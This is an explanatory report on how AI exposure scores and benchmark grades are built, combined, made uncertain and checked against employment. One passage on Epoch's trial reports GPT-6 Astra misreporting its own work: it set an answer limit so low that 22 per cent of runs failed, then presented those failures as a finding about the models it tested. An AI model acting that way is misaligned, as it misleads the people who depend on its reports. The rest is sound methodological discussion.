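Henseke and colleagues also changed one part of the rating process at a time. The table shows how consistently two ratings ordered the 1,100 combinations, where 1 means perfect consistency.

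| What differs between the two ratings | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Only the random seed (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Version of the model, within Google | 0.745 |

Two versions of Google's model differed about as much as models from different companies. Some researchers run one model many times with different random seeds, which determine the chance element in its answers, and report that the answers hardly change. That stability is therefore little evidence of how another model would have answered.

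Changing the question affected the answers more than changing the rater did. When Henseke and colleagues had a model use the original 2023 rubric, which asks for a single class, its agreement with its own earlier ratings was only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine raters.

Averaging helps with the part of the error that differs between raters. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.75, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of nine:

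9 × 0.75 / (1 + 8 × 0.75) = 0.96

This is also the figure that Henseke and colleagues report.

They didn't stop at the average, however, because that would have hidden the disagreement from anyone who used the scores. They ran every analysis nine times, once with each rater's scores, and reported the full range. To summarise the nine results, they averaged the estimates and combined two kinds of uncertainty:

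total variance = W + (1 + 1/9) × B

W is the average sampling variance, which comes from having surveyed only some workers. B is the variance of the nine estimates around their average. For example, moving up the exposure ranking by its interquartile range, the width of its middle half, raises the probability that a worker reports using AI software by 22.6 percentage points. The standard error from sampling alone is 2.7 points, and the nine estimates have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The combined standard error is

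√(2.7² + 10/9 × 2.0²) = 3.4 points

A study with a single rater would have reported something close to 2.7 and looked more precise than it was.

How much the choice of rater matters depends on the analysis. After 2022, pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2 per cent relative to less exposed ones, for the same step up the ranking. The estimated fall was between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent for all nine raters, and disagreement between them made up only about 5 per cent of the total variance. For new job adverts, after adjusting for how much of an occupation's work people do from home, the estimates showed a significant rise for seven raters and a slight fall for two, and disagreement made up 98 per cent of the variance.

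The likely reason is that exposure and working from home have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so the adjustment removes most of what the raters agree on and leaves what they disagree on. Henseke and colleagues do not treat either result as an effect of AI. They also warn that their nine models aren't a random sample of all possible raters, so the combined standard error describes this panel and could be too small for other panels.

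### When all the raters make the same mistake

Henseke and colleagues describe a rating as a sum, which in words is

rating = true exposure + error shared by all raters + error of this model + error on this item

Averaging over many raters shrinks the last two terms, but not the shared error. Suppose nine models all learned from the same news articles that bookkeeping will disappear, and each therefore scores bookkeepers 0.2 too high. Their average is also 0.2 too high, even though they agree perfectly, and adding a tenth model trained on the same articles would not correct it.

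The AI raters' scores may correlate highly because they all separate desk work from manual work. Ogut and Yin took 232 O\*NET ratings of skills, abilities and working conditions, with no AI scores among them, and reduced them to the single dimension that best summarised them, which runs from manual work to work with texts and computers. Its rank correlation with their combined AI exposure score was 0.87. Rai likewise found that two of the most-cited exposure scores, including GPT-4's from 2023, largely re-label how much thinking an occupation involves. The raters may be right that desk jobs are more exposed than roofing, but that can be learned without seven or nine language models, and it doesn't help a government choose between retraining accountants and retraining paralegals.

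Ogut and Yin tested whether the four models' errors were related by removing the part that all the scores had in common. The remainders were almost uncorrelated, which makes it less likely that two of the models share a quirk that the others lack. The test can't rule out an error common to all four, because removing the common part would remove that error too. Ogut and Yin acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that a distortion of the scale shared by all the raters can't be detected from their scores.

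Agreement also depends on which scores are included. A sixth score, which Michael Webb built from the text of AI patents, correlated at about 0.1 or less with each of the others. Ogut and Yin left it out of their combined score because it appears to measure something else. They set the exclusion rule before looking at any employment results, which is good practice, but the remaining scores naturally agree better than all six do.

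Checks against outside data can inherit the error too. Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's measure of how much people use Claude for each task is set to zero for any task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023, regardless of actual use. If new scores match this measure well, part of the match may be agreement with the old labels.

Human raters are only a partial remedy. The index of Henseke and colleagues had almost the same correlation with the 2023 human labels (0.758) as with GPT-4's (0.753), which is evidence against a bias found only in machines. But human raters also read the news, so they could share GPT-4's mistakes about AI. Detecting a shared mistake requires a method that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, such as timing clerks with and without it.

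### Passing the tests and being fit to use

When an AI system has done the work, graders can inspect the result, and if it is computer code, they can run it. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main programming benchmarks, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The AI system changes the project's code, and automatic tests determine whether it has solved the problem. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, decides whether to merge the change or reject it.

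METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with manual review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38 per cent of a set of real programming tasks, plus or minus 19 points. METR then examined 15 of the model's changes by hand, and none of those that had passed the tests was ready to merge as it stood. The sample was small and covered only one model, so the figure of zero is weak evidence.

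In a later, larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes). They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the result describes systems that are now at least a year old.

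The maintainers also reviewed the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted. This allowed METR to correct for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. If the maintainers accepted only 70 of 100 human solutions and 35 of 100 AI solutions, for instance, the corrected rate for AI would be 35 / 70, or 50 per cent.

Some of the rejected changes were untidy, which is a matter of taste. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to do what the problem required, and these were real faults that the tests had missed. METR adds that the AI had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer normally would, so the result is not evidence of a fundamental limit on what it can do.

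Tests can also fail correct work. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) notes that in February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified had stopped being a useful measure of the best models. One reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training, and another was that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports similar flaws in other coding problems and explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change. If the original programmer named a new function "sum_invoices" and the test requires that name, an equally good function called "total_invoices" fails, even though the problem report never mentioned a name.

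OpenAI has an interest in finding that tests are too strict, since its own models lose points on them. But its finding is compatible with METR's. The formula at the start of this section also works for test results, with s as the share of good solutions that pass and f as the share of bad ones that pass. Take s = 0.9 and f = 0.3:

| True share of good solutions | Share that passes the tests |
|---|---|
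| 20% | 42% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The same tests score a weak system too high and a strong one too low, which narrows the measured gap between them from 70 points to 42. In 2025, when systems produced many poor solutions, the main worry was that bad ones would pass. As systems improve, good solutions that fail account for more of the error. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points between two models may reflect only which one happened to use the expected function names.

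One response is to change the standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best in its comparison. We can't subtract this from a SWE-bench score to find out how much the stricter standard lowers scores, because the two benchmarks use different problems. Maintainers also disagree with one another, so a benchmark of this kind needs something like METR's human baseline before anyone can say what a perfect score would be.

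Expert comparison, which GDPval uses for legal briefs and care plans, shows whether graders prefer the AI's work to a professional's, but not whether either is good enough to use. A firm that wants to send out invoices needs to know whether they are correct, and learning that the AI's mistakes were no worse than the clerk's is little help.

### What AI raters are good for

Some questions require so many ratings that only AI raters can realistically provide them. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, with and without added context, which produced about 263,000 ratings. At one a minute, a person would need roughly 4,400 hours, or more than two working years, and would probably be less careful by the end. Rating every pair also removes the need to use a classifier to extend 70 labels to 702 occupations.

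AI raters make it easy to repeat a study with one thing changed. Henseke and colleagues could vary the wording of their prompt and compare the answers, whereas human raters would remember what they had said the first time. Repeating a study years later is harder if the company has withdrawn the model, so downloadable models like those Mouchel and colleagues used are a safer choice.

A new model can't simply replace an old one in the middle of a series, because the two may score the same tasks differently. When *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* used older versions of two of its eight raters, average task scores were about 0.1 lower. In the British study, average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across three generations of Google's model. A researcher who switched raters between two years could therefore report a rise or fall in exposure that came entirely from the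 switch. Having both models rate the same tasks at the changeover would reveal the difference between them.

Henseke and colleagues cite research showing that language models favour their own answers when they act as judges, so a model shouldn't grade its own work or that of closely related models. It also helps to divide the judging between people and models. Epoch AI asked three models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software without AI. The project had already merged these changes, so the models only had to estimate the effort, not decide whether the work was good enough.

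### A procedure for labelling and grading

The following steps use the example of an AI system that prepares invoices, but they apply equally to exposure labels.

1. **Define the standard as a decision.** "The head clerk would send this invoice without changing it" leaves less room for interpretation than "the invoice is of good quality". Settle this before choosing raters, since in the British study a new question changed the ratings more than a new rater did.

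2. **Recruit people who do the work.** For exposure labels, add people who know the AI systems, and collect each group's answers separately before they talk to each other. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers judged their reviews to be of high quality, which gave them a reason not to rush.

3. **Use several raters, and include human work.** Have at least two people check the same invoices without seeing each other's answers. Mix in some invoices that the clerk prepared and the firm has already sent, without saying which they are. If the raters reject a fifth of those, their standard is stricter than the firm's.

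4. **Keep the uncertain items.** Suppose raters accept 60 of 100 invoices, reject 25 and can't decide about 15. Dropping the 15 gives a success rate of 71 per cent (60 / 85). Keeping them gives a range from 60 to 75 per cent, which is a more honest answer.

5. **Publish the disagreement.** Release each rater's answers, along with kappa or a correlation, and the share of yeses for each rater. An average alone doesn't let a reader distinguish raters who differ in strictness from raters who pick different items.

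6. **Re-grade a sample by a second method.** Include both passes and failures, because a check of the passes finds only bad work that got through, and a check of the failures finds only good work that didn't. Suppose an automatic check passes 83 of 100 invoices. An accountant examines 20 of the 83 and finds 2 mistakes, then examines all 17 failures and finds that 5 were correct. The best estimate of the number of correct invoices is

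   83 × 0.9 + 5 = 79.7

The estimate is close to the original 83 because the automatic check's errors, on roughly 13 invoices, largely cancelled out. It could be off by about ten invoices either way, since the accountant examined only 20 of the 83 passes. If the accountant examined the other 63, the only remaining error would come from the accountant's own mistakes.

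## Combining the scores and reporting how much the choices matter

A checked pass rate for invoices doesn't yet tell a firm anything about a whole job. Suppose that a clerk's job consists of five tasks, and that testers have measured how often an AI system does each of them correctly:

| Task | Share of working time | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing invoices | 40% | 0.9 |
| Matching payments to invoices | 25% | 0.7 |
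| Answering customers' questions | 15% | 0.6 |
| Chasing late payments | 10% | 0.2 |
| Settling disputed bills | 10% | 0.1 |

Five common ways of combining these figures give results from 0.008 to 0.655:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 5 | 0.50 | success on a task picked at random from the list |
| Time-weighted average | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 + … | 0.655 | share of the clerk's hours that go into work the system would get right |
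| Time on tasks with a pass rate of at least 0.8 | only invoices qualify | 0.40 | share of hours the firm could hand over if it insists on 80 per cent reliability |
| Weakest task | the lowest rate | 0.10 | success where the firm most needs a person |
| All five tasks | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.008 | chance of handling one case of each task without a mistake |

A firm that wants to save hours should look at the 0.655 or the 0.40. If it wants to manage without the clerk, the 0.10 matters more, because customers will still dispute their bills. The plain average is good enough for comparing two systems on the same list, but it is a poor guide to the job because it gives disputes and invoices equal weight.

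The time-weighted average depends on the assumption that the invoices the system gets wrong take as long, on average, as the ones it gets right, because pass rates count invoices rather than minutes. If the tenth of invoices that it gets wrong are complicated and take up half of the clerk's invoicing time, the result falls from 0.655 to 0.495.

The 0.008 figure is based on the assumption that failures on different tasks are unrelated. Even without that assumption, the system can't get all five tasks right more often than it gets the hardest one right, so the true chance is between 0 and 0.10.

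Sometimes a single success is enough, as it is for an attacker who can keep trying. If the five tasks were five separate ways of breaking into a company's network, the chance that at least one of them works would be

1 − (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.99

Jo and Wilson describe the "all" rule and the "any" rule, which come from educational testing, where a question may require all of several skills or any one of them. They also point out that even using the plain average, as nearly all AI tests do, means assuming that every question is equally informative about capability.

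### Where the weights come from

Time is the most obvious way to weight the tasks in a job, but cost and importance are also reasonable. Suppose the firm could hire someone at $20 an hour for the first three tasks but would have to pay $40 an hour for someone to handle late payments and disputes. Weighting by cost would then give those two tasks a third of the total weight instead of a fifth. To weight by importance, the firm could ask its managers to rate each task from 1 to 5.

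| Weights (%) | Invoices | Payments | Questions | Late payments | Disputes | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Time | 40 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0.655 |
| Cost of hiring | 33 | 21 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 0.57 |
| Importance (3, 4, 3, 5, 5) | 15 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 0.44 |

Weighting tasks by time suits a claim about hours, and weighting them by cost suits a claim about money. Importance ratings are harder to interpret, because a manager may call a task important when it is frequent, when mistakes are expensive, or when only one person in the office can do it.

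An estimate for a whole economy also needs weights for the occupations. If 90 clerks each earn $40,000 a year and score 0.655, and 10 accountants each earn $120,000 and score 0.3, the average weighted by the number of workers, as in the 47 per cent estimate, is 0.62. Weighting by pay lowers it to 0.57, because the accountants are a tenth of the workers but receive a quarter of the wages.

Benchmark designers use weights even if they never mention any. When they average over all questions, each type of task counts in proportion to the number of questions about it. Suppose they write 100 bookkeeping questions, and 60 are about invoices because those are easy to write and mark. Another 25 are about payments, 10 about customers' questions, 3 about late payments and 2 about disputes. The same system would now score 78 per cent.

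GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is unusually explicit about its mix of domains. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose a general benchmark's domains by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make good use of the best models, so they picked eleven domains, including chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and left out government, real estate and insurance. Their choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but the best model's score of 12 per cent would be a poor basis for saying that AI can do 12 per cent of the economy's work, since most people work outside those eleven domains.

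### What a cut-off does to small changes

With the cut-off at 0.8, matching payments adds nothing to the headline figure if the system gets 79 per cent right, but adds a quarter of the clerk's hours if it gets 80 per cent right. That one-point improvement raises the headline figure from 40 to 65 per cent of the hours, while the time-weighted average rises by only a quarter of a point. Moving the cut-off also changes the headline figure, which is 80 per cent at 0.6, 65 per cent at 0.7, 40 per cent at 0.8 or 0.9, and zero at 0.95.

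A task can also pass the threshold by luck. Suppose the testers try each task 20 times. If the system's true success rate for payments is 0.7, it will get at least 16 of the 20 right about 24 per cent of the time and so appear to qualify. Across all five tasks, there is a 31 per cent chance that luck alone will produce a headline figure other than 40 per cent.

A cut-off can still be the right choice, because people often have to make a yes-or-no decision about a piece of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI systems on regular work at Epoch AI against the standards the organisation applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the items on the grading lists, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it.

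A report could satisfy most items on a list and still be misleading. For example, one of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was to set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and then to present these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

However, the zero also depends on which tasks were included. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Had they kept it, the share of acceptable work would probably not have been zero. If testers drop every task that AI masters, the pass rate can stay at zero for years while AI takes over more of the work, so testers should report how many tasks they have dropped.

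### Many benchmarks on one scale

Combining whole benchmarks is harder than combining tasks because few models have taken all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. The formula comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

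C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. A program searches for the values that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

An invented example shows how the method compares models that have no test in common. Model A scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark, and model B scores 50 per cent on a hard one. A third model took both benchmarks and scored 88 per cent on the easy one and 12 per cent on the hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model's ability is two units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and two below that of the hard one, so the benchmarks are four units apart. B is therefore four units above A, because a model that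 scores 50 per cent has an ability equal to the benchmark's difficulty.

The data can't determine the zero point of this scale, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model with 165 is not 10 per cent better than GPT-5. A gain of 10 points is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

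Four strong models released between April and July 2026 had these scores in Epoch AI's table from September:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the order of these four could easily be different. The highest score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro equals about three weeks of progress.

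Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, as Hong notes. Epoch fits all the scores together, so new results can also change the scores of old models, and even their order. In the September table, Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly behind GPT-5 Pro, at 149.97 to 150.29. Epoch AI's later page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives 173 as the best score of any model and puts Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of GPT-5 Pro, at 152 to 151.

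One overall score can't show what a model is good at. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with an overall score of 170. A firm that needs a model mainly for software engineering should choose Claude Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

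Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture ability, and say they chose it for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The formula can only treat such differences as errors. It still predicts fairly well, explaining about 81 per cent of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The index is therefore useful for following progress over several years, but much less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

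### When the ranking changes with the index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also publishes a general index. It combines nine evaluations, including tests of office work, programming, banking tasks, science and factual knowledge (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*). GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on this index, equal to GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), but it was ahead of both on the ECI. Both indexes could be right, because they use different tests and combine them differently. "The most capable model" therefore has no clear meaning unless the writer names the index.

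The firm separately measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

A model can do well on the general index and still have a high guess rate. Suppose customers ask the clerk's firm 100 questions. One model answers 60 correctly and guesses at 60 per cent of the rest, so it gives 24 customers wrong information. Another answers only 50 correctly but guesses at 10 per cent of the rest, so it misinforms five. The firm may well prefer the second model, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

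AA-Omniscience, the test behind the guess rate, is one of the nine evaluations in the general index. If all nine counted equally, a model could make up for losing 18 points on it by gaining 18 on a programming test. Someone who can't tolerate a particular kind of failure should therefore set a separate limit for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for AI safety, that testers report capability, resistance to misuse and openness about safety practices separately instead of merging them into one safety score.

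Both indices also leave out price and speed. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November with 65 points, but it took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). That could be reasonable for checking a legal contract but far too slow and expensive for an invoice.

### How precise a benchmark score is

If a system prepares 83 of 100 randomly chosen invoices correctly, its true success rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. The standard error of a pass rate p from n independent tasks is

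√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.038

The true rate will lie within two standard errors of the result about 95 per cent of the time. Here, that range is roughly 76 to 90 per cent. Halving the margin requires four times as many invoices.

If a second system gets 87 right on a different 100 invoices, its lead is four points, with a margin of 10 points either way. The test doesn't show which system is better. Giving both systems the same invoices helps, because then neither gets an easier batch. Suppose they both get 80 right, the first alone gets 3 right, and the second alone gets 7 right. The lead is still four points, but the margin shrinks to about six. Calculating this margin requires the results for each invoice, not just the two totals.

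The formula for the standard error also requires independent tasks, and many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones. Suppose the 100 invoices come from 10 suppliers, with 10 invoices each, and a system that can read one invoice from a supplier can usually read the others. The number of invoices that would give the same precision if they were independent is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

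Here m is the number of invoices per supplier and r is the correlation between results for the same supplier. With r = 0.5, the 100 invoices give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error around 83 per cent grows from about 7 points to 17. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, and if r were 0.1 within each project, they would give about as much information as 100 independent problems.

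Scores on small subsets of tasks are even less precise. GDPx has 206 tasks, or about 19 per domain if they are evenly spread. If a model solves 2 of 19, its true success rate in that domain could be anywhere from about 1 to 33 per cent. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall but is bad at software engineering. The claim about software engineering rests on only a fraction of the tasks, so it needs a much larger gap in scores to be convincing than the claim about the overall lead does.

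Benchmarks also measure ability less precisely as models approach the maximum score. In the ECI's formula, scores rise most steeply around 50 per cent and flatten out near the top, so an error of one percentage point in the score corresponds to an error in ability 5.3 times as large at 95 per cent as at 50 per cent. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example in which one benchmark result puts a model's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75, whereas a score of 95 per cent would put it at 176, give or take 4. The example assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. Scores near the top usually vary less, and if sampling is the only source of noise, the ratio falls from 5.3 to 2.3. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks found that 29 had largely stopped distinguishing between the best models.

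Few researchers report any of this. Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16 per cent of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A margin of error matters when scores are close, and rankings at the top often depend on two or three points. A lead of 40 points on 500 tasks hardly needs one, and leaving it out doesn't make a result wrong.

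### Reporting every defensible result

The choice of weights, cut-off and grading standard can change a result much more than sampling error can. The best protection is to list the defensible choices before seeing any results, calculate the result for every combination, and publish all the results.

Suppose the clerk's firm wants to know what share of the clerk's hours it could hand over to the system. Weighting by cost or importance would answer a different question, so those options don't belong on the list. That leaves three choices on which reasonable people could disagree:

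- **The month.** The time shares used so far come from an ordinary month. At the end of the year, late payments and disputes each take 20 per cent of the time, invoices 25, payments 20 and customers' questions 15.
- **The grading standard.** The pass rates used so far count only work that needs no changes. If the firm also accepts work that the clerk can correct in under a minute, the rates rise to 0.95, 0.82, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.15.
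- **The cut-off.** The firm could hand over tasks with a pass rate of at least 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

These make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The table gives the share of hours the firm could hand over under each of them, in per cent:

| | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month, no corrections | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary month, small corrections | 80 | 65 | 40 |
| End of year, no corrections | 45 | 25 | 25 |
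| End of year, small corrections | 60 | 45 | 25 |

To find out which choice matters most, average the results for each option. Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the average from 62.5 to 32.5 per cent, a difference of 30 points. The month makes a difference of 17.5 points and the grading standard one of 12.5. The firm's report could then read:

> In October 2026, the system could take over between 25 and 80 per cent of the clerk's hours. The result depends most on how reliable the firm needs the system to be. Our main estimate is 40 per cent, assuming an ordinary month, no corrections and a cut-off of 0.8. We specified these assumptions before the test.

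Each of the 12 results also has a sampling error, which the firm should state separately. More testing would reduce that error but not the disagreement about the cut-off.

The table for the clerk's job leaves out the test conditions, which may matter more than anything in it. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported two official results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark. The organisation behind the benchmark recorded 62.7 per cent with its standard software around the model and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for the provider's own system. OpenAI highlighted the higher figure, but both are useful if readers see them together.

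### Releasing the results for each item

Readers who disagree with the list of choices can try their own only if they have the underlying results. Every AI evaluation produces what the Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix, a table of results with a row for each system and a column for each task, but most testers publish only the averages.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish the whole table by default, with the content of each task, the test conditions and the systems' answers. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

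With such data, an outsider can apply different weights, compare two systems on the same tasks and check whether similar tasks fail together. The data can also expose faulty questions. If weak models get a question right and strong ones miss it, the official answer may be wrong. An average can't reveal this or show whether a rise in scores comes from better models or from questions that leaked into their training data.

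The best argument against publication is that it can cause that leak. A compromise is to publish the result for every task, with its type and source, but keep the wording of some tasks secret. Readers could still reweight the results and calculate the margins, although they couldn't check the secret tasks for mistakes. The clerk's firm would have another reason to keep the wording secret, since its invoices contain customers' names and prices.

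Published data should include the date and the test version as well as the system. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 61. In November, the newer Fable 5.2 led the index with 65. The drop is more likely to come from a change in the index or the test settings than from a decline in Anthropic's models, but someone who charted the two scores might conclude that the models had become slightly worse.

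### Are ranges any use?

Managers and ministers can sometimes act on a range as wide as 25 to 80 per cent, though they often complain that they can't. If the system pays for itself once it takes over 20 per cent of the clerk's hours, the firm should buy it, because all 12 results are above that. If the firm wants to halve the clerk's hours, the answer depends on the assumptions, and a single figure of 40 or 65 per cent would have hidden this. Four of the 12 results are above 50 per cent, but this doesn't mean that the chance of success is 4 in 12, because the number of results depends on how many options the analyst wrote down.

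A range also shows what to measure next. Here the cut-off matters most, and the firm can work it out. Suppose each piece of work takes the clerk 10 minutes, checking the system's version takes c minutes, and finding and repairing a mistake takes another 15. Handing over the work saves time if

c + 15 × (1 − p) < 10

If a check takes 5 minutes, the pass rate p must exceed 0.67, and if it takes 7 minutes, 0.8. Timing the clerk for an afternoon could therefore settle most of the argument. With the cut-off fixed at 0.8, the range narrows from 25–80 to 25–65 per cent. If the firm is interested only in ordinary months, the range narrows further, to 40–65 per cent.

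The opposite complaint is that an analyst can make any result look too uncertain to be useful by adding unrealistic options. A cut-off of 0.1 would extend the range to include all of the clerk's hours, though no firm would hand over disputes to a system that gets nine out of ten wrong. An analyst could also make the range look narrow by leaving out inconvenient options. In a column for IZA World of Labor, Yin recommends that researchers show the range of plausible estimates but gives no rule for deciding which estimates are plausible.

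No mechanical rule determines which options to include, but two habits help. Analysts should write down a reason for each option before seeing how it affects the result, and they should ask someone who expects a different answer to add and delete options. In the dispute over automatable jobs, Osborne and Frey would have deleted the model that gives a taxi driver a lower risk for having a PhD, and Arntz and her co-authors would have deleted the assumption that all bookkeepers do the same work. Each side could have shown how the result changed without the option it objected to. The White House reported the two sides' estimates as a range of 9 to 47 per cent, without indicating which choices explained the difference.

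## Checking the result against employment, use and real work

Listing every defensible choice shows how much the result can vary, but not which version is closest to the truth. To judge that, an analyst has to check the score against evidence that was not used to produce it and that would probably look different if the score were wrong.

Measures of potential are hard to check because the outcomes that governments record depend on so much else. In simplified form,

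employment later = employment now × (1 + growth in demand) × (1 − potential × adoption)

Here potential is the share of the work that machines could do, and adoption is the fraction of that share that firms hand over to them, which depends on cost, law and habit. Suppose demand for bookkeeping grows by 15 per cent in five years. Employment rises by about 9 per cent if machines could do 98 per cent of the work and firms hand over 5 per cent of that, but also if machines could do only 10 per cent and firms hand over half of that. The job statistics would look the same in both cases, although the potential differs almost tenfold.

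### The Oxford scores and later job growth

Coelli and Borland allowed for this problem when they compared the 2013 scores with US employment. They tested whether employment had grown more slowly between 2013 and 2018 in occupations with high scores than in those with low scores, not whether 47 per cent of jobs had disappeared. Growth should have been slower in the high-scoring occupations if automation affected employment at all and the scores put occupations in roughly the right order.

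For up to 701 occupations, they ran regressions of the form

growth in employment = a + b × Oxford score + c × routine work

Routine work follows rules that a programmer can write down. Since 2003, economists had used this concept to explain the effects of computers, usually by sorting jobs into four groups (routine or not, mental or manual) or by giving each occupation an index of routine tasks.

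| Measure of routine work included | b, in percentage points | Standard error | Variation in growth explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −6.6 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| four groups | −2.7 | 2.9 | 8.4% (8.2% without the Oxford score) |
| index of routine tasks | −1.6 | 4.2 | 5.4% (5.3% without the Oxford score) |

When Coelli and Borland left out measures of routine work, an occupation with an Oxford score of 1 grew by 6.6 points less than one with a score of 0, and chance would rarely produce so strong a link. When they included either of their two measures of routine work, the Oxford scores added almost nothing. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1 per cent, and the other three groups by 11 or 12 per cent. The Oxford method had put 81 per cent of the routine office and sales jobs at high risk, so its scores largely repeated what the older classification showed.

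The standard errors are large, however. With the four groups included, b could plausibly lie anywhere between −8 and +3, so the scores may still have held some extra information. Coelli and Borland also tried the longer period from 2010 to 2018 and again found no detectable contribution from the scores.

Their result does count against one of Frey and Osborne's claims, that existing frameworks "seem inadequate" for explaining how technology affects work beyond routine tasks. Over these five years, the older framework did better.

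*Oops*, from the think tank ITIF, extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and treated the 47 per cent as a failed forecast. ITIF has also published an article called *All Automation Is Good Automation*. *Oops* noted that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. The number of insurance underwriters, which it described as the occupation at highest risk, had grown by 16.4 per cent, while the number of recreational therapists, at the lowest risk, had fallen by 8.9 per cent.

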